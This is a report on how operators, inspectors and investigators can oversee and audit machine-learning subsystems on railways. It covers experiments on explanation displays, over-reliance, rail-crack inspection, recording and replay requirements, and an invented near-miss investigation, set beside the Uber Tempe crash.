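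| What the simulated AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Marked everyone | 95 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66 |
| Missed someone in plain view | 54 |
| Missed someone hard to see, close by and in the train's path | 36 |
| Missed someone hard to see, far away and outside the train's path | 82 |
| Marked everyone, but also an object (second experiment) | 79 |

The missed person's position affected the ratings more than anything else, although participants knew that the AI could not take it into account. Judging a complete train this way makes sense, because EPSF also wants applicants to weigh errors by their consequences, but it is misleading for a detector that does not know where the track is. Participants were lenient about misses on the platform, but a detector that misses a crouching person there may well miss the next one between the rails.

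Participants also paid little attention to how long a miss lasted. The average rating was about 69 when the AI missed someone in two of the ten images, 56 when it missed them in three, and 58 when it missed them in all ten. On a train, the difference between missing someone in three images and in all ten could be decisive, because a detector that finds the person in seven images may still trigger the brakes in time.

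The ratings also depended on how Müller asked the question. For misses in plain view, participants gave the whole sequence an average rating of 54, but when they rated the ten images one by one, the average was 69. A railway that wants to use such ratings as evidence has to choose the method beforehand, or a manufacturer could pick the more flattering one.

Participants judged false alarms less serious than misses. But almost all the false alarms were outside the train's path, and when Müller compared them only with misses outside the path, participants judged the misses worse only if they were close to the train. In the third experiment, some sequences contained both errors. Adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the average from about 72 to 65, less than half the drop caused by a false alarm alone in the second experiment. An assessor who has already noticed one serious error may therefore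 give too little weight to the next.

Participants praised the AI for marking people who were too far away for them to see, and the false alarms in the second experiment did not make them noticeably more cautious. A driver who cannot see the person cannot tell a correct detection from a false alarm, so besides marking the image, the display would need to show a closer view of the same spot or a reading from another sensor.

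### How people read concept explanations

The first experiments showed people only where the AI had detected someone. Concept explanations add example images, and people have to infer from these images which pattern the model responded to. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such explanations.

Another 33 participants looked at 60 images that a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not dangerous. They first said whether each decision was correct. Then they saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated its performance. The table uses the example of a person walking on the track. The ratings are averages over all the scenes that both the AI and the participant judged dangerous.

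| What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the track | 91 |
| People doing various things on the track | 79 |
| People standing on the track | 81 |
| People walking on the track, beside it or away from it | 66 |
| People in blue jeans | 44 |

Müller expected the second row to do as well as the first. A model that responds to people on the track, whatever they are doing, has learned something more useful than one that responds only to walking. But participants rated this generalisation lower than the exact match, and about the same as the snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. They noticed when the relation to the track was wrong, but they noticed the blue jeans more.

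The explanations made less difference when participants thought the decision was wrong. When they considered a scene dangerous and the AI did not, every kind of snippet averaged between 14 and 33, and only the irrelevant snippets did clearly worse than the others. These participants had already found the error by looking at the scene. Explanations are more useful when the output looks right but the model reached it for a bad reason.

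It is debatable whether participants were wrong to care about the action, since someone walking may leave the track sooner than someone standing. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) therefore used the background as the irrelevant feature. If all five concept images show the same background as the classified image, the model has probably used that background and may fail elsewhere on the line. If the backgrounds vary, the model has probably ignored them, as it should.

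Müller and Klausing showed 59 participants 128 combinations of an image, an AI decision and five concept images. They varied four features, and participants rated the AI from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

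The instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the model would fail on other images, so they should have preferred varied backgrounds. On average, they made no clear distinction. Of the 59 participants, 40 gave nearly the same ratings to varied and repeated backgrounds, 14 preferred repeated backgrounds and five preferred varied ones. When the distance from the track varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, which means they favoured a model that seemed to recognise the place instead of the danger.

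Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. Participants may have judged whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger, and ignored the background because it was irrelevant. In practice the problem would be harder to spot, since the concept images might all come from sunny days or rural areas without repeating a scene.

These studies drew participants from a university pool and used no real AI. Train drivers or trained assessors might do better. The studies measured ratings, not how many errors people caught with and without an explanation, so they show how people misread explanations but not whether explanations improve decisions.

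### What 68 studies of heat maps found

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies that measured people's performance with saliency maps, the research term for heat maps. In 47 of them, researchers compared performance with and without the maps. Performance improved in at least one respect in 26 studies and worsened in 14, while 33 included a comparison in which the maps made no difference. These counts overlap because one study can have several results, and they do not indicate how large the effects were.

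The task explains much of the variation:

| Task | Effect of the maps |
|---|---|
| Discovering that a model relies on a misleading feature | Usually helpful |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Helpful during training |
| Understanding why a model confuses two similar classes | No help |
| Recognising everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Diagnosing medical images, finding mines in sonar images | Usually no benefit |

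The maps helped mainly with questions about the model, such as when an engineer wants to know whether a detector relies on the platform behind a person. They rarely helped with questions about the image, such as when an operator has to decide whether there is a crack in a rail.

The maps' usefulness also depended on the task, which matters even more in service. They were usually more helpful for assessing the model when its output was wrong, but they helped people judge the image only when the output was right. In one medical study, maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present but also led physicians to diagnose it in healthy patients. The operator needs help most when the model is wrong, which is when a heat map is more likely to mislead.

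Some results suggest that people take little specific information from the maps. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces, and distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones. In another, well-placed maps made people agree with the model whether or not it was right. People given both the maps and the model's output usually did no better than the model alone.

In older research on visual inspection, a correct mark reliably helped people find a target. Looking for a crack is this kind of task, so a heat map that marks the right place on an ultrasonic trace may help an inspector considerably. But the same research found that people overlook targets when the mark is missing and report nonexistent ones when it is in the wrong place. Müller left studies of target detection out of the review because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the model's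 advice.

Only about 9% of the studies involved experts in the subject of the images, and about half reported any statistical analysis, so the review does not establish how an experienced rail inspector would perform. It does show that nobody should assume a benefit without testing for it on the actual task.

Maps did worse than extended versions or other methods in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them, and adding concept images improved results in every study that tried it. The review covers work up to February 2024, and the later XRAISE experiments make this result less encouraging for railways. Müller and Klausing point out that the earlier successes usually involved one isolated feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Danger on a railway depends on relations between a person, the track and the train, which are harder to read from a set of images.

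### Relying too much on advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. An operator can do this by accepting a false report or by looking less carefully where the system has reported nothing. The second is harder to notice because the operator never consciously accepts anything.

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. In an invented example, an operator judges 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, first without an explanation and then with one:

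| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 893 of 950 | 931 of 950 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Right decisions overall | 92.3% | 94.6% |

With the explanation, the operator makes more correct decisions but catches only half as many errors. If the operator is there to catch errors, the explanation makes the railway less safe. A trial should therefore report how often people reject wrong outputs separately from how often they accept correct ones.

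One countermeasure is to show how confident the model is. In one study that Müller reviewed, people could adjust their agreement to a confidence score, but with heat maps they agreed more with uncertain outputs and less with confident ones. Networks are often overconfident, so the railway first has to check that, for example, about 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. Many systems show no score when they report nothing. A crack detector could show the sites that fell just below its threshold, so that the operator can question those results too.

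Another countermeasure is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other delays in 2021 with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Maintenance planners could easily work this way, but delaying an obstacle alarm until the driver has given a judgement would use up braking distance.

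The training that EPSF wants for operators must do more than tell them about the model's weaknesses. In the background experiment, participants still ignored repeated backgrounds after hearing the warning. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In two studies in Müller's review, learners saw heat maps as feedback while they practised telling similar categories apart, and they did better in a later test. Rail inspectors could practise the same way on old recordings where a manual test has established the right answer, including some that the model got wrong.

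The effects of training fade, and real cracks are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports address this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. A railway could put recordings of known cracks among the day's ultrasonic traces, some with no mark from the model and others with a mark in the wrong place.

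Test cases also measure over-reliance directly. If an inspector catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. At one planted error per working day, the test takes ten weeks. The software has to remove the planted cases before anyone orders a repair. Tests for drivers belong in a simulator, because a false obstacle on a real journey could cause an emergency stop.

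### Checking rails for cracks

Suppose that the model in EPSF's rail-inspection example works with ultrasonic measurements. A test vehicle sends pulses of sound into the rail and records the echoes, and the depth of whatever reflected a pulse is

depth = speed of sound × time / 2

Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres per second, so in a rail 172 millimetres high, the echo from the bottom returns after about 58 microseconds. An echo after 20 microseconds comes from something 59 millimetres below the surface, such as a crack or a bolt hole. A steep crack may reflect little of a vertical pulse, so test vehicles also send pulses at an angle. The ISO standard *Infrastructure ferroviaire* (2024) sets requirements for such tests and their evaluation.

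The operator can then judge a flagged site in four steps:

1. The software displays the trace without the model's mark, and the operator notes any suspicious echo.
2. It reveals the mark and the model's confidence.
3. If either the operator or the model suspects a crack, a team tests the rail at that site by hand, with a different probe.
4. The team records the result, including those cases where it finds no crack.

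The trace does not depend on the model's parameters, but it comes from the same sensor as the model's input. If the probe lost contact with the rail, neither the model nor the operator has useful data. An experienced operator can often notice this because the bottom echo is missing too. The software should then label the section "not tested" instead of "no crack". The manual test is a second source of data, and it takes precedence over the model and the operator's reading of the trace.

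These steps still reveal little about cracks that the model has missed, as EPSF recognised. Suppose a line has 100 cracks. The model flags 200 sites, and manual tests confirm cracks at 80 of them. The tests show that 40% of the flags were right, but they do not reveal the other 20 cracks.

The railway could look for missed cracks by testing unflagged track at random. The line has 100,000 ten-metre sections, 20 of which contain a missed crack. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the railway would have to test about 14% of the line, or 139 kilometres, by hand. Concentrating on tight curves, welds and heavily used track would find cracks sooner, but the sample would no longer give a fair estimate for the whole line.

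It is much cheaper to have a person read a random sample of the recorded traces without the model's marks. This can reveal echoes that the model misread, though not cracks that produced no usable echo. For those the railway needs a second inspection method. Suppose that a camera independently finds 50 cracks on the same line, 40 of which the model has also found:

share of cracks the model finds ≈ 40/50 = 80%

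total number of cracks ≈ 80/0.8 = 100

Together the two methods have found 90 different cracks, so about 10 remain. This estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold. A camera can find only cracks that reach the surface, and the ultrasonic model may be better or worse at finding those inside the rail. If both methods easily find large cracks and miss small ones, their findings will overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the railway will underestimate how many cracks are left.

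Camera inspection from ordinary trains is at an early stage. Radosavljevic (2025) presented a prototype that runs a small YOLOv8 network on board. The tests fed simulated data from a train travelling at up to 160 km/h into real on-board hardware and measured how quickly the system transferred and processed it. They help show whether the equipment is fast enough, but a railway also needs to know how many cracks the system finds on a real line.

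### A diagnostic assistant in Belgium

Published detection rates for learned crack detectors in regular service are hard to find. The nearest well-documented example is a system that Belgium's national operator, SNCB, uses to diagnose faults on its trains (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024, *Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions*). Whenever a technical incident delays a train by at least six minutes, the system searches the messages from the train's onboard equipment and suggests which of 12 subsystems, such as the doors or the brakes, caused the problem.

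Technicians can read the suggestion on their phones within seconds, while a diagnosis in the workshop takes days. On incidents outside the training data, the system typically reaches an F-measure of about 80%. On one fleet's training data, it correctly identified over 90% of the real faults in several common categories, including doors and couplings, and over 90% of its suggestions in those categories were correct. But it had great difficulty with rare categories, such as traction faults, which occurred about once a year in that fleet.

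Each suggestion rests on a short set of messages. One such set combines a moving train, an invalid speed check by a trackside beacon and a request for emergency braking. This is more useful than a heat map because the technician can look up the messages in the log and consider whether they could have caused the incident. In the review, Müller cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they let people verify the output. The Belgian suggestions nearly meet that condition, though Tod and colleagues did not test whether technicians make better diagnoses with them.

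If the system and the technician disagree, a designated expert investigates, and the result improves the training data. This catches many errors, but if a technician accepts a wrong suggestion, no expert investigates and the wrong diagnosis can enter the training data as a confirmed case. Tod and colleagues ask how technicians can stay critical enough not to trust the system blindly.

SNCB could measure the problem by hiding the suggestion in a random tenth of incidents until the technician has made a diagnosis. A fleet of 300 vehicles has 50 to 100 incidents a month, so this would give 60 to 120 independent diagnoses a year. If technicians agree with the system much more often when they can see its suggestion, experts can check whether the extra agreement comes from better diagnoses or from blind trust.

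### What an operator can use in the time available

A driver would have to read a cab display far faster than participants read any of the explanations in the experiments. Müller and Klausing's participants took 60 to 90 minutes for 128 images, or roughly 30 to 40 seconds each. A train at 100 km/h travels 800 to 1,100 metres in that time. Some of the time went on instructions and clicking a scale, and experts would be quicker, but a driver also has to watch the track.

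| Time available | What the operator can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Direct view, route knowledge, a separate sensor's alarm, a limit monitor's warning | No time to work out why they disagree |
| Minutes | Unmarked image or trace, earlier recordings of the same place, confidence score, a colleague's opinion | The image or trace may share the model's sensor |
| Days | Manual test, second inspection method, concept images or heat maps for finding possible causes | Cracks can grow while the operator waits |

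An operator who has only seconds to act needs a simple signal and a response agreed in advance. If the camera system's output is "track clear" but the radar indicates an obstacle, the driver should slow down or stop without first examining a heat map. The display should show the two results separately.

Drivers can also check the system against their own knowledge of the route. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people recruited through the British drivers' union ASLEF. The interviewees were cautious about automation but positive about assistance, especially with reading signs and signals. Two explained that drivers have to know where signals and level crossings are kilometres ahead, and that learning this for a new route takes weeks or even months. A driver who knows the route may notice that the system has skipped a signal, but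 cannot tell from that knowledge whether the signal is red. Drivers who leave signal reading to the system may also lose practice in looking for signals.

An operator who has a few minutes can compare the trace with the previous inspection of the same spot. A new echo at 59 millimetres is more suspicious than an old one from a bolt hole. A colleague can also read the trace, but should not hear the model's result or the first operator's opinion beforehand.

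If a manual test has to wait for days, the operator needs to keep trains safe in the meantime. For a suspected crack, it can impose a temporary speed restriction or, if the trace looks serious enough, close the track until the team has tested the rail.

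## What investigators can use after an event

After an incident with a learned subsystem, the railway may have to decide whether to suspend it on a whole fleet. All trains with the same version of the model should produce the same output for the same input, so an error on one train can recur on every other. By contrast, a suspected crack affects one stretch of track, and a worn brake pad usually endangers only one train.

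Investigators use the urgent check to decide only whether the subsystem is under suspicion, and the in-depth study to find out why it made the error. Both require recordings from the moment of the event, which cannot be created afterwards.

### What must exist before the event

Under requirement R3, EPSF wants people to be able to reproduce what the subsystem did. To do this, they need its input data and the subsystem in the state it was in at the time. EPSF suggests freezing the learning process before the train enters service, and asks in question Q3.1 whether this is necessary and sufficient.

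Freezing a subsystem's parameters is the sensible way to let investigators reproduce its output. A subsystem that kept learning could save its parameters after every change, but every change would produce a version that nobody had validated. Investigators need more than the parameters, because the output also depends on the detection threshold, the camera calibration, the map and the pre-processing software. In many detectors it also depends on information carried over from earlier images, for example to follow a moving person. A railway should therefore archive the complete software with all its settings, and log which version each train was running on which day.

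The inputs can be taken from the sensor's output, some stage of the pre-processing, or the last step before the model. EPSF wants applicants to justify their choice. The data volumes below are for a hypothetical camera that takes ten pictures a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and a model that receives them scaled down to 640 by 640.

| What the train records | What an analyst can find | What stays hidden | Data per hour |
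|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Errors in the pre-processing and in the model | Anything the sensor failed to capture | 112 GB |
| Pre-processed colour images | Errors in the later steps and in the model | Damage done by the earlier steps | 224 GB |
| Model inputs | Whether the model gives the same output again | Everything upstream, such as a crop that cut off a person | 44 GB |
| Outputs only | What the subsystem reported, and when | Why it did so, as replay is impossible | Under 0.1 GB |

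Raw data takes up less space than pre-processed images here because the sensor measures one 12-bit brightness value per pixel, which pre-processing turns into three 8-bit colour values. Raw data is also the most useful to an analyst, who can recalculate the later stages from it but cannot recover the original picture from the model's input.

The train can store a fingerprint, or hash, of each model input. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different number. An analyst who recalculates the input can therefore confirm that it is identical to the original by comparing their fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints add only about 1 MB an hour. Ordinary video compression alters the pixels, so the replayed model would no longer receive the same picture, although compression would save far more space than the fingerprints take up.

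Recording at 112 GB an hour for 20 hours a day fills almost 7 TB in three days, so trains will have to overwrite old recordings. A common solution is to save a recording permanently when an event such as emergency braking triggers it, but a missed obstacle doesn't trigger a save. The train must therefore keep everything long enough for a witness to report a near miss, which could take a day or two.

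The recordings also need a common time. The camera, the train recorder and the signalling installation may each have their own clock, and at 160 km/h a half-second difference between clocks causes a 22-metre error in the train's position. An analyst can correct a constant difference by finding an event that appears in several recordings, such as the moment the brakes are applied. It's better if the train regularly logs how much its clocks differ.

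Finally, investigators have to be able to show that nobody has changed the data. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations* (Ziakkas, Henneberry and Lekea, 2025) discusses AI that investigators use themselves, but its list of things to preserve also suits a learned model on a train. The list consists of versioned code, fingerprints of the data, settings and a log of what the model did. The fingerprints should go to a second organisation straight away, because otherwise anyone who can alter a recording can also replace its fingerprint.

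### Today's recorders and the AI Act

Current train recorders hold very little of this. European operating rules require them to store speed, emergency braking, signals passed without authority, any override of the train protection, and the use of the horn and doors. On trains with ETCS, the juridical recording unit (JRU) also stores the driver's inputs and the messages the train exchanges with the track. EPSF mentions the JRU as a model of secure storage, but no one could replay a camera system from its contents. Many trains also have forward-facing video cameras, but these belong to a separate system, and the learned model may have received a different picture.

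The EU's AI Act does not close this gap. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. However, only a few of the act's articles apply to products covered by certain older laws, including the directive on railway interoperability, and Article 12 is not one of them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, slightly changed the list of articles but kept this arrangement. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but these do not apply directly to trains, so railways should not expect a logging duty on that date.

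The EU AI Act's logging requirements apply to railways only through future railway rules. Under the provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106*, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new interoperability rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 12, which covers logging, but "taken into account" leaves the Commission room to decide what a train must log. The duty to keep logs for at least six months is in a different part of the act, which the Commission need not consider.

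The amended act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An obstacle detector on a driverless train clearly qualifies. A signal-reading aid for drivers would also qualify if its failure endangered people, even if the supplier called it mere assistance.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not apply directly to trains either, although its definition of a serious incident would include a death caused by a learned model, according to the marked-up text of the act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Railways have their own reporting rules. Until there are specific rules on recording, either the operator has to require the recordings in the purchase contract or the authority has to make them a condition of authorisation.

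### Replay and what can go wrong with it

A replay should begin well before the event. The analyst loads the archived software onto the same type of computer, feeds in the recording of the ten minutes before the event and compares the new outputs with those the train logged. At ten images a second, this gives 6,000 comparisons. If they all match, the analyst can have some confidence in the replay of the event itself. If many differ, something is missing from the archive or the test bench.

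Hardware is one possible reason a replay gives a different result from the original run. A different graphics processor may use another method for the same calculation and round the results differently. EPSF requires trains in service to have the same hardware configuration as in the validation tests, and the replay should use it too.

Even the same processor can give slightly different results from one run to the next. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The order affects the result because many networks calculate in single precision, which keeps only about seven digits. In this arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the added 1 is lost in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the outcome when a detection score is very close to the threshold.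 If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.4999999, a person may be detected in one run and missed in the next. The analyst should repeat the replay many times and report how often each result occurs.

Timing is easier to overlook. If the computer on the train was overloaded, it may have skipped images or delivered its output too late for the train to brake. A test bench without that load will process every image and may detect the person. To reproduce the error, the analyst needs to know when each image arrived, whether the model processed it and when the model produced its result.

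The recording may also omit the early stages of processing. If it contains only the model's inputs, a replay can reproduce the wrong output exactly and make the model appear to be the cause, even if pre-processing had already corrupted the image. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), seven of 19 interviewees who work on such systems for cars raised problems with traceability, including the difficulty of tracing a poor result to one module when a system combines learned models with ordinary code. One added that a module may work properly by itself and cause strange behaviour only in combination with another.

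Even a perfect replay shows only what the subsystem did. To establish whether the output was right, investigators need evidence that does not come from the model, such as another camera, a witness, the signalling records or a survey of the track. A survey can establish where a person was standing and how far away the front of the train was when that spot came into clear view, which investigators need to know to decide whether a detection would have come in time.

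Ziakkas and colleagues mention an incident in a rail yard in which two witnesses disagreed about a hand signal. Software that tracked people through the surveillance video helped establish that nobody had given the signal. The software only helped to find the video images that served as evidence, and people could examine those images directly. The paper gives no further details of the case.

### The first hours after a near miss

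Suppose a driverless train is running at 50 km/h at dusk when a man walks along the track ahead of it. The train does not brake, and he jumps clear at the last moment. A witness calls the railway, and the control centre stops the train four kilometres further on. The operator has had 30 trains of this type in service for four months. All the recordings in this invented case are technically possible.

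The duty team works through five steps:

1. It locks the recordings and copies them before anyone restarts the train's computers, because a restart could erase their working memory. It sends the fingerprints to the investigation body.
2. It reads the ordinary train recorder, which shows a steady 50 km/h and no brake command. The recorder is independent of the model's parameters and input data, and contains no machine learning.
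3. A person watches the video from a separate camera, mounted outside the windscreen. The man is visible from 250 metres away, or for 18 seconds. This evidence has the same kinds of independence as the recorder.
4. The team reads the subsystem's own log, which shows "no obstacle" throughout. The log is not independent, but the team only uses it to find out what the subsystem reported.
5. An engineer replays the recording on a spare unit at the depot, which also gives "no obstacle". The replay uses the same model and data, so it is independent only in organisation, because the operator runs it without the manufacturer.

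At a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, the train needed about 138 metres to stop. The subsystem therefore had about eight seconds, or 80 images, to detect the man in time. It failed to do so, so there is reason to suspect it.

The operator should write the rule for this decision before the first train enters service, when nobody is under pressure to keep a timetable running. A simple version could look like this:

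| Separate evidence | Subsystem's log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person visible in time to brake | "No obstacle", or a detection that came too late | Suspend the subsystem on all identical units |
| Person visible in time to brake | "Person", in time | Examine the braking decision and the brakes, and suspend trains that share the suspected part |
| Person appeared too late for any train to stop | "No obstacle" until the person appeared, then "person" | Continue, and keep the recordings for the in-depth study |
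| Missing or unclear | Any | Suspend until better evidence is available |
| Person visible in time to brake | Missing or unreadable | Suspend |

Trains can keep running while the subsystem is suspended if the railway has enough drivers to put on board.

The replay in step 5 can strengthen the suspicion but should not remove it. If the spare unit had detected the man, the team would still not know why the unit on the train had missed him. The computer might have been overloaded, which could happen on the other 29 trains too.

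A single miss also does not prove that the model is worse than the railway assumed at authorisation. If the safety case predicts three such misses a year across the fleet, the chance of at least one in the first four months is 63%. If it predicts one in 30 years, the chance is about 1%, and the prediction was probably wrong. Even in the first case, the operator has reason to suspend the trains, because EPSF's criterion is a serious and imminent risk, and a miss within the predicted rate can still have a cause that recurs every evening. A railway that accepts three misses a year should therefore plan for about three suspensions a year.

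The decision to suspend cannot wait for the official investigation. Under EU law, each country's investigation body has up to two months to decide whether to investigate, according to *Guidance on the establishment and work of the National Investigating Bodies* (2025), a handbook by the NIB Network, the European network of these bodies. The body must investigate serious accidents but may choose whether to investigate a near miss. Some countries want investigators on site within two or three hours, but investigators make recommendations and do not control operations. The operator is the first to decide whether to suspend, and the safety authority can impose restrictions if the operator does not act.

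### The following weeks

In the invented case, investigators first replay the ten minutes before the event, and all 6,000 outputs match the log. Then they compare the raw images with the model's inputs. The man is easy to see in the raw images, but he has almost disappeared into the dark background in the model's inputs. The model gave him scores between 0.22 and 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

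The raw images also contain a bright streak, the reflection of a cab lamp in the windscreen. The pre-processing adjusts every picture so that its brightest area becomes white. Because of the streak, this adjustment darkened the rest of the picture, including the man.

D-RISE can point to this cause only if the investigators mask parts of the raw image and rerun the pre-processing each time. The man's score then rises whenever a mask covers the streak. If they mask the model's input instead, the streak will appear unimportant, because the picture is already too dark by that stage.

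The investigators then test this explanation by removing the streak from the raw images, which raises the man's score to about 0.8. Removing a patch of the same size from the gravel beside the track hardly changes the score. An edited image could still mislead them, so they also place a dummy where the man was walking and drive the train towards it at dusk, under protected conditions. The subsystem misses the dummy in 14 of 20 runs with the present windscreen, but detects it in time in all 20 runs with the older type.

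| Step | Tool | Independent of the model in |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the replay | Archived software, train hardware, output log | Organisation only |
| Find the faulty stage | People comparing raw images with model inputs | Parameters and technique, but not data |
| Look for a cause | D-RISE on the raw images | Organisation only |
| Test the cause | Edited images and replay | Organisation only |
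| Confirm it on the track | Dummy at a surveyed position, two windscreens | The known position of the dummy, which gives the right answer without the model |
| Search for similar failures | Another company's detector, followed by human review | Parameters and organisation, but not the camera |

The organisation is independent in these steps only if people outside the manufacturer carry out the work.

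The depot records show that nine of the 30 trains have the new windscreen. To find out whether they have missed other people, the investigators turn to the fleet's stored recordings from dusk. These cover 400 hours, or 14.4 million images, far too many for people to watch. Another company's detector therefore searches them for people on or near the track, and a person confirms each case:

| Windscreen | People found in the recordings | Missed by the train's subsystem |
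|---|---|---|
| New type | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| Old type | 160 | 1 (0.6%) |

If the windscreen made no difference, a result this uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,600 searches. The actual numbers of misses could be higher, because the second detector uses the same raw images and may have missed some of the same people. The investigators can also search the event reports that French operators must send to EPSF, which receives more than 20,000 a year. Another operator may have reported a train that failed to react at dusk without connecting the failure to the windscreen.

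The operator can now return the 21 trains with the old windscreen to driverless service, provided that the one miss among them has a different and acceptable explanation. The team could not have known in the first hours that these trains were different. All 30 had identical software, but trains should count as identical only if everything that affects the picture is the same, including the glass in front of the camera.

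The study still has to explain why the trains had the new windscreen. Accou (2023), in *Elements of an in-depth safety investigation*, sets out what the European Union Agency for Railways expects of such studies. For equipment and software, investigators should explain why a component was in a certain state or performed in a certain way. Accou recommends tracing the causes back from each factor to the one behind it. Here, the subsystem missed the man because the pre-processing had darkened the picture, the reflection caused the darkening, and the new windscreen caused the reflection. The depot fitted the windscreen without a camera test because its parts list classed windscreens as bodywork. The most useful recommendation may therefore concern that list rather than machine learning.

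### What recorded data revealed in Arizona

There seems to be no published railway investigation of a learned subsystem yet, partly because railways have so far used machine learning mainly where safety does not depend on it. One could exist, though, in a language or archive that few people search.

Britain has investigated failures of conventional railway software. In 2017, trains on the Cambrian line in Wales ran without their temporary speed restrictions after a signalling computer restarted. The rail regulator, ORR (2020), reported that Network Rail wanted an industry-wide response to one of the recommendations from the investigation, because such software can be on trains as well as beside the track. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) is now investigating a dangerous failure of the European Train Control System (ETCS) near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. Neither case is known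 to involve a learned model.

The best-documented example comes from the road. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The recorded data gave investigators this timeline:

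| Time before impact | What happened | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle | Driving system |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | The system changed its classification several times | Driving system |
| 1.2 seconds | The system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path | Driving system |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road | Camera facing the operator |
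| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Driving system |

Fortune (2019) reported the first detection and the changing classifications. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported the last classification, which came too late for the car to brake safely and avoid the pedestrian. The details about the operator come from an NTSB summary.

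An ordinary train recorder would have shown only that the vehicle did not brake. Investigators could have suspected a broken sensor, a missed detection or a fault in the brakes. The log ruled out the first two, because the radar had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The problem was how the system handled the detection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. When it classified Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle, it expected her to continue in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, an assumption that better sensors alone would not have corrected.

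Investigators could not tell from the driving system's data why the operator had not intervened. A camera facing her, independent of the driving software, showed that she was looking down at the centre console. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, neither of which investigators would have found by studying only the learned models.

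This evidence existed largely because the car was a test vehicle. The investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the camera system recorded video and that Uber's engineers regularly reviewed parts of it for development. The operator of a train in regular service has no such reason to record, so investigators may find much less evidence unless someone has required recording.

The final report came about 20 months after the crash and differed slightly from the preliminary report, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact. The difference changed nothing here, but a half-second error in detection time could matter to a railway deciding whether a train had enough distance to stop. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB what its revised software would have done in the same situation. Such a claim is useful, but an investigator would need the software and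 the recordings to confirm it.

### Who should hold the model and the tools

The organisation with the best access to a model is seldom the most independent one. EPSF wants the operators, its own staff and BEA-TT, the French body that investigates the most serious accidents, all to be able to understand why a model gave a particular result. They do not all need the same access:

| Holder | What it should hold | Reason | Conflict or weakness |
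|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Recordings, version log, a spare unit for replay | Has to decide within hours | Loses money when trains stop |
| Manufacturer | Source code, training data, development tools | Can explain and correct the model | Judges its own product |
| Safety authority | Fingerprints of every authorised version, reports from all operators | Can compare events across the country | Authorised the train |
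| Investigation body | Legal access to everything, and its own means of replay | Has no stake in the train or its authorisation | May lack machine-learning specialists |

EU law requires the investigation body to be independent of railway companies and manufacturers' assessors, and functionally independent of the safety authority. The NIB Network's guidance recommends that the body have the power to demand all the information it considers necessary, including images from forward-facing cameras. It should also be able to hire outside experts, after making sure that they have no conflict of interest.

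Manufacturers already help investigation bodies read train recorders. This is reasonable for a speed record, which investigators can check against the distance between two stations. The result of a replay is harder to check. A manufacturer's test bench may differ from the train in small ways that nobody notices, and the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

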